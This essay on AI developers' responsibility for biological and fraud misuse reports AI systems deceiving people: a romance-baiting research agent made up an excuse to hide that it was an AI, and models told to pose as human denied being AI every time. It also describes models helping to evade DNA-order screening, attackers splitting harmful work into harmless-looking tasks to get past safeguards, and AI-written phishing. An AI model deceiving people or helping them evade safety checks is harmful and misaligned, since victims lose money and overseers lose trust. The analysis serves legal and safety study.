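Expert forecasts help only a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers, but that doesn't show the forecasts became more accurate. Forecasters had expected 27 per cent of AI users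 and 12 per cent of the others to complete the core tasks, but only 5 and 7 per cent did. Since they misjudged an eight-week trial by this much, their estimates for events that almost never happen deserve even less confidence.

But the uncertainty doesn't excuse the developer, because some precautions are worth taking whichever plausible figure is right. A filter that costs $20 million and halves the added risk would save $50 million even on the lowest estimate above. The developer can also reduce the uncertainty better than anyone else, because it can run trials before releasing a system. A developer that never measured uplift has no better excuse than Königs's engineer, who could not excuse herself by saying that her vehicle was unpredictable.

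A new copy of a biology textbook that is already in every library provides almost no uplift. This is one response to critics who may object that if tiny probabilities count, almost anything could be too dangerous, including such textbooks.

### Research that doesn't get done

Precautions also burden people who mean no harm. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else, but that the same capabilities help researchers develop treatments, and that the two uses are often hard to tell apart. If a filter delays a medicine, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody will be able to identify those patients or the people the filter saved.

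*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85 per cent because too many had been false alarms, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. The change illustrates how a developer's duties depend on its technology. Suppose a broad filter halves the added risk in the example, saving $500 million a year, but costs legitimate research $800 million. Under Hand's formula, the developer may leave it out because it costs more than it saves. But the developer would be careless to leave out a better filter that blocks 85 per cent fewer requests, and so costs research only $120 million, while still saving $450 million.

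Some people would still want the broad filter because they think helping to cause deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. Checking who users are reduces the conflict. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. But identity checks are weakest against a qualified scientist with bad intentions, and the users Anthropic blocked in September were scientists.

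### When several suppliers each replace one skill

A user who lacks every relevant skill might get them from several sources. An AI system could supply the plan, a DNA synthesis company could make genetic material to order, and a contract laboratory could do the manual work. An AI that cannot make up for a novice's lack of manual skill may therefore add more risk than the laboratory trial suggests, if the novice can pay someone else to do that work. The novice remains the principal, and laboratory staff who think they are doing ordinary research are innocent agents.

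Each of three suppliers might assume that the other two will stop a dangerous customer. Suppose each supplier's checks catch 90 per cent of dangerous customers and fail independently. Then one in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If each supplier relies on the others and weakens its own checks so that they catch only 50 per cent, one in eight gets through, which is 125 times as many.

The checks may not fail independently either. The spies who used Claude split their attack into tasks that looked harmless, and a similar trick could deceive several suppliers at once. If 5 per cent of dangerous customers have a story that fools all three, about 5.1 per cent get through even when each check independently catches 90 per cent of the rest.

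Nobody can check everything, so people must sometimes be allowed to rely on others. German courts apply a "principle of trust", which began in road traffic cases and now also covers surgical teams. A surgeon may assume that the anaesthetist is doing the job properly unless there are signs of trouble. The comparison with the AI developer is weak, because the members of a surgical team know each other's duties, while the developer may not know which companies its user will approach.

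Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in the federal rules for risky research. An AI system might also help a customer get around the screening. Anthropic's tests indicate that Mythos 5.1 can sometimes do so on paper, though not reliably. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused to help with such evasion. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time, as did all the versions with full safeguards. A developer cannot reasonably rely on another company's check if its own product may help people evade that check.

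ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a proposal for nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but governments would mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme. Using several layers is sensible, but it does not settle who is responsible if they fail.

Having three careless suppliers instead of one does not cut each supplier's responsibility to a third, but their contributions to the harm can differ. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that this user tries, a 0.9 chance of finding a suitable AI system, a 0.9 chance of finding a suitable DNA company, and a 0.1 chance of finding a laboratory that asks no questions. If all four were needed, Kaiserman's formula gives the user a contribution of 0.89, the laboratory 0.09, and the AI system and the DNA company 0.01 each. The supplier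 that skips its checks when others are strict contributes the most after the user. So the more reason a supplier has to rely on the others, the more it contributes if that reliance is mistaken.

Perhaps none of the three knows enough to be an accomplice. The developer has seen only the plan, the DNA company only the order, and the laboratory only the material it received. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court held that a company can be treated as knowing what its employees collectively know, but that rule doesn't combine the knowledge of separate companies. A court might therefore find that a single business selling all three services knew about a plot that three separate suppliers could each truthfully deny knowing about.

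## Who deceives the victim when an AI runs the fraud?

Fraud is mainly communication, so a chatbot can do most of it, whereas it can't handle cells for a novice. The system in the running example might have sent the company's finance department a false invoice instead of breaking into its accounts. Unlike a break-in, an invoice works only if someone believes it. If the AI wrote the invoice and answered the department's questions, the man who got the money never told the company anything false, so it is less obvious that he deceived anyone.

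### Deceit through a machine

Gardner lists deceit among the wrongs that people commit only by nonproxyable acts, so nobody commits it by contributing to another person's deceit. On this view, the user in the invoice case seems to be an accomplice to a deceit by the AI. That would be strange, since the AI can't legally be a principal.

But Gardner's rule concerns contributions to a wrong that another person commits. Suppose a man falsely tells his young nephew that a neighbour's bank is about to fail, and asks him to pass this on. The boy believes it and tells the neighbour, who believes it too. The boy hasn't deceived her, because he thought he was telling the truth, so the only deceiver is his uncle. Gardner's rule is therefore compatible with innocent agency as long as the messenger isn't a deceiver too.

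The two conflict if the AI is a deceiver. On Dennett's view, a fraudulent chatbot can intend the victim to believe its replies. If that is enough for deceit, the user is only an accomplice, like someone who pays a hitman. However, Gardner is writing about wrongs, and a wrong is something the wrongdoer has to justify or excuse. Some orchids attract male bees by resembling females, and biologists call this deception, but nobody thinks the orchid has done wrong. If an AI system isn't responsible for anything, it can mislead people without committing the wrong of deceit, and the user commits that wrong.

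The US wire fraud statute covers anyone who devises a scheme to defraud and "causes to be transmitted" a message that carries it out. His guilt under the statute therefore doesn't depend on whether he lied to the company. One might say he deceived it without lying, since lying means saying something one believes to be false.

### A cloned voice

In 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Florida, got a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, crying and saying she had hit a pregnant woman while texting at the wheel. A man claiming to be the daughter's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail, and Brightwell gave it to a courier within the hour. Her daughter had been at work all morning. SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) says the fraudsters had synthesised the voice from a fragment of audio.

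If a person chose the words and software supplied only the voice, this was level 3 of replacement, and the person deceived the victim using the software as a tool. The man who posed as a lawyer lied in his own right. If the courier believed he was working for the courts, he was an innocent agent.

Hardly anyone can pass for a particular woman when talking to her mother, so the software supplied a rare skill. But fraudsters ran the same scheme before voice cloning, using a sobbing caller on a bad line, so the software probably helped less than the rarity of the skill suggests.

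### An automated friend

At level 4 the system makes up the lies as it goes along. Romance-baiting scams suit this well because the fraudster spends weeks befriending someone online before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, built an agent that could do the befriending. One volunteer, who thought the agent was a man, asked whether he was using AI to write his messages. The agent answered that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. The researchers had told the agent to hide that it was an AI, but it came up with the excuse itself.

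A fraudster who used such an agent would resemble Joan, who killed Bill intentionally without intentionally opening box eight. He wants the victim to believe whatever will make her pay, so he deceives her intentionally even if he never learns which story worked.

Trafficked workers in guarded compounds now send many of these messages. A worker who lies under threat of violence still deceives the victim, though the threat may excuse him, so on Gardner's account the manager who gives the orders is an accomplice to the deceit. If the manager replaces the worker with an AI agent, he becomes the principal, because there is no longer another deceiver between him and the victim. Courts could convict him of fraud in either case.

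The manager also no longer needs anyone to keep choosing to lie. A human operator who reads that the victim has just lost her husband might feel pity and stop. A manager who uses an AI agent may never see that message, but he is no less to blame, because he chose to run the fraud without a human operator who might stop.

### Can an AI persuade better than a person?

Gressel and colleagues tested their agent on 22 people, who thought the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant messaged two partners on WhatsApp, a person and the agent, and believed both were people. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform.

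Participants trusted the agent more than the human partners (p = 0.007). The agent persuaded 46 per cent of them (ten people) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (four people). If the difference were typical, the uplift ratio would be 2.5.

The study may not be typical. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. The two partners recommended different apps, and every participant had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The agent also needed skilled builders, who gave it a memory, typing delays and small spelling mistakes. A novice could not have built it by asking a chatbot for help, but could buy one from someone else.

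Trials of phishing, in which fraudsters pose as a trusted source in messages, provide more evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. A link was clicked by 12 per cent of the control group, 54 per cent of those sent emails by human experts, 54 per cent of those sent fully automated emails, and 56 per cent of those sent emails an AI produced with human help. The AI did about as well as the experts, with or without human help.

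A much larger trial found a clear human advantage. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university during its security training.

| Email | Written by | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | A person | 4.1% |
| Generic | AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised | AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised | A person | 24.2% |

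The AI was no better than a person at writing generic emails and much worse at personalised ones. The human writer was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, so a novice using the AI might still do better than a novice without it. The AI models were small enough to run on an attacker's own computers, and newer models would probably do better. Comparing the AI's generic and personalised emails may exaggerate the effect of personalisation, because most people who got generic emails had no public information online. In one subgroup that did have public information online, 7.6 per cent clicked on a generic email.

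Personal details can also backfire. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails that drew on up to four levels of information about their jobs. With each added level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28 per cent, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do at work.

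Carrier Management (2025) describes a test by Heiding and Reuters in which about 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written emails. As reported, the test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that chatbots can produce effective scams but not that they improve on what scammers could write themselves.

### Reaching more people

The expected number of people who fall for a fraud is

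V = n × p

where n is the number of people the fraudster contacts and p is the chance that each one falls for it. Better persuasion raises p, and greater scale raises n.

Czybik and colleagues' human writer spent seven minutes on each personalised email. At that rate, a fraudster working by hand could write 68 in an eight-hour day. Suppose an AI could send all 3,310 of its personalised emails from the trial in the same time, at about $0.03 each.

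- by hand: 68 × 0.242 = 16 clicks
- with AI: 3,310 × 0.100 = 331 clicks

The AI's emails are less than half as persuasive as the fraudster's own, but the AI reaches 49 times as many people and gets about 20 times as many clicks. If the fraudster would otherwise have spent only that day writing emails by hand, there is about a 95% chance that a given click would not have happened without the AI. But anyone he would have written to himself was less likely to click on the AI's email than on his. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, which would make it worthwhile to target people whom fraudsters once ignored as unprofitable.

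### What scam networks use AI for

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from scam operations, most of them low-level workers. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 staff, 87 per cent handled the early conversations, often by copying from scripts. These operations had therefore made much of the persuasive skill unnecessary before they had AI. After the researchers began asking about AI, all 34 insiders they interviewed said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Translation fully replaces a skill, since it lets workers defraud people whose language they can't speak.

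None of the insiders described a fully automated scam. They said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI, and that senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), a bank investigator said in August 2026 that the tools he had studied suggest effective replies to a human operator but do not automate the scam.

Developers' threat reports mostly agree. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most automated case. A network probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men, and a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered those who responded. People using ChatGPT then took over and pressed the men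 for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though its main evidence is what the scammers typed. It also thinks targeted advertising did much to attract victims, and advertising affects n more than p.

### Losses

The FBI first published separate figures for AI-related crime in its report on 2025. Its complaint centre received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million out of a reported total of $20.877 billion. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the AI figure a minimum. AI-related complaints made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of losses. The average loss was about $40,000 in the AI-related complaints and $21,000 overall, but this doesn't show that AI makes victims lose more, because victims may be more likely to notice AI in elaborate frauds. Few could tell that a chatbot had polished an email.

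Total reported losses rose from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, but these totals don't show how much of the rise was due to AI. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that true losses were about $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, as beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports. Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the $6.3 billion seems to be the FBI's AI figure scaled up, not independent evidence of how much fraud involves AI.

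### Victims who take part

Brightwell withdrew the money and handed it over herself, whereas a hacked company may take no part in the crime against it. Her choice doesn't relieve the fraudsters of responsibility, because it wasn't informed in Hart and Honoré's sense. They made her something like an innocent agent in her own loss.

People blame fraud victims, and mock jurors sometimes shift an AI's share of the fault onto the victim. American courts traditionally would not reduce the damages a deliberate fraudster owes because the victim was careless, but they might reduce what a careless developer owes. The developer's argument that the victim was careless gets weaker as the AI gets better at deceiving people, because when 54 per cent of people click on an email, clicking on it is hardly a sign of unusual carelessness.

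Hindsight makes victims look more careless than they were. After Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Before the reveal, nearly all of those who had doubts had decided that the AI was human. A juror who already knows a message was fake is likely to overestimate how easily the victim could have spotted it.

### Answering for a pattern

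Many requests from fraudsters do not look suspicious by themselves. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes recruitment scammers who asked Claude to make clumsy English read like a native speaker's. Millions of honest people ask for the same thing, and a developer that refused them all would do far more harm than good.

Filters that check one message at a time have the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues ran three of them on 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days, and every alarm was false. The scammers' messages in these conversations were merely friendly. In a separate test, one of the filters caught almost all the tax scams because those contained threats.

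The evidence is easier to see across a whole account. The Cambodian network had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes searching large volumes of conversations for patterns of misuse. Other companies can also supply information a developer lacks. A lead from WhatsApp started the investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). With this kind of monitoring, a developer that knew only that some users are fraudsters learns about particular accounts, as Backun knew about his particular buyer. Monitoring also means searching through honest users' conversations, which is a burden under Hand's formula.

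Suppliers have been prosecuted for ignoring fraud they knew about. JBizNews' *FBI Shuts Down India Call Center Fraud Ring* describes a case in which two executives of an American call-tracking company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said the executives had learned that customers were running fake technical support schemes and failed to report it.

A developer can take some precautions without identifying fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues instructed 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, then asked them in several ways whether they were AI. The models denied it every time. A developer could train its models to admit they are AI when someone sincerely asks, though it would have to make exceptions for fiction and role-play.

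MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. That is a good reason not to block every conversation about scams, but it doesn't excuse carelessness about the scams ChatGPT helps with. The comparison is also between numbers of uses rather than amounts of money.

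A developer's responsibility for a pattern of fraud differs from its responsibility for a single act because it rests on a different decision. The developer may be blameless when its AI corrects one scammer's English, but may still be at fault for running the service without looking for scam networks. Gardner discusses accomplices who contribute to a particular crime without adding to the total number of crimes, such as someone who lends a burglar tools he didn't need. By contrast, a developer may increase the number of frauds even though nobody can say which ones would not have happened without its AI.

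If a user tells an agent to write to everyone on a list and 331 people fall for the fraud, he has wronged each of them separately, even though he gave only one instruction. In Zimmerman's terms, he is to blame for more than someone who gave the same instruction and deceived nobody, though he may be no more blameworthy.

The developer's case is harder for courts because they decide claims one victim at a time. Suppose a scam network would defraud 1,000 people a year without AI and defrauds 1,300 with it, and each victim loses $10,000. A careless developer has added 300 victims and $3 million in losses. But any given victim has only a 0.23 chance of being one of the 300, so every claim fails the but-for test and the developer pays nothing. If the AI had raised the number of victims to 2,500, the chance would be 0.60. Every claim could then succeed, and the developer might owe $25 million for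 adding $15 million in losses.

Paying each victim in proportion to that chance would produce the right total in both cases. California's supreme court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), when women injured by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. The court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its market share. The drug had caused their injuries and the doubt was about who made it, whereas a fraud victim often can't show that the AI made any difference to her.
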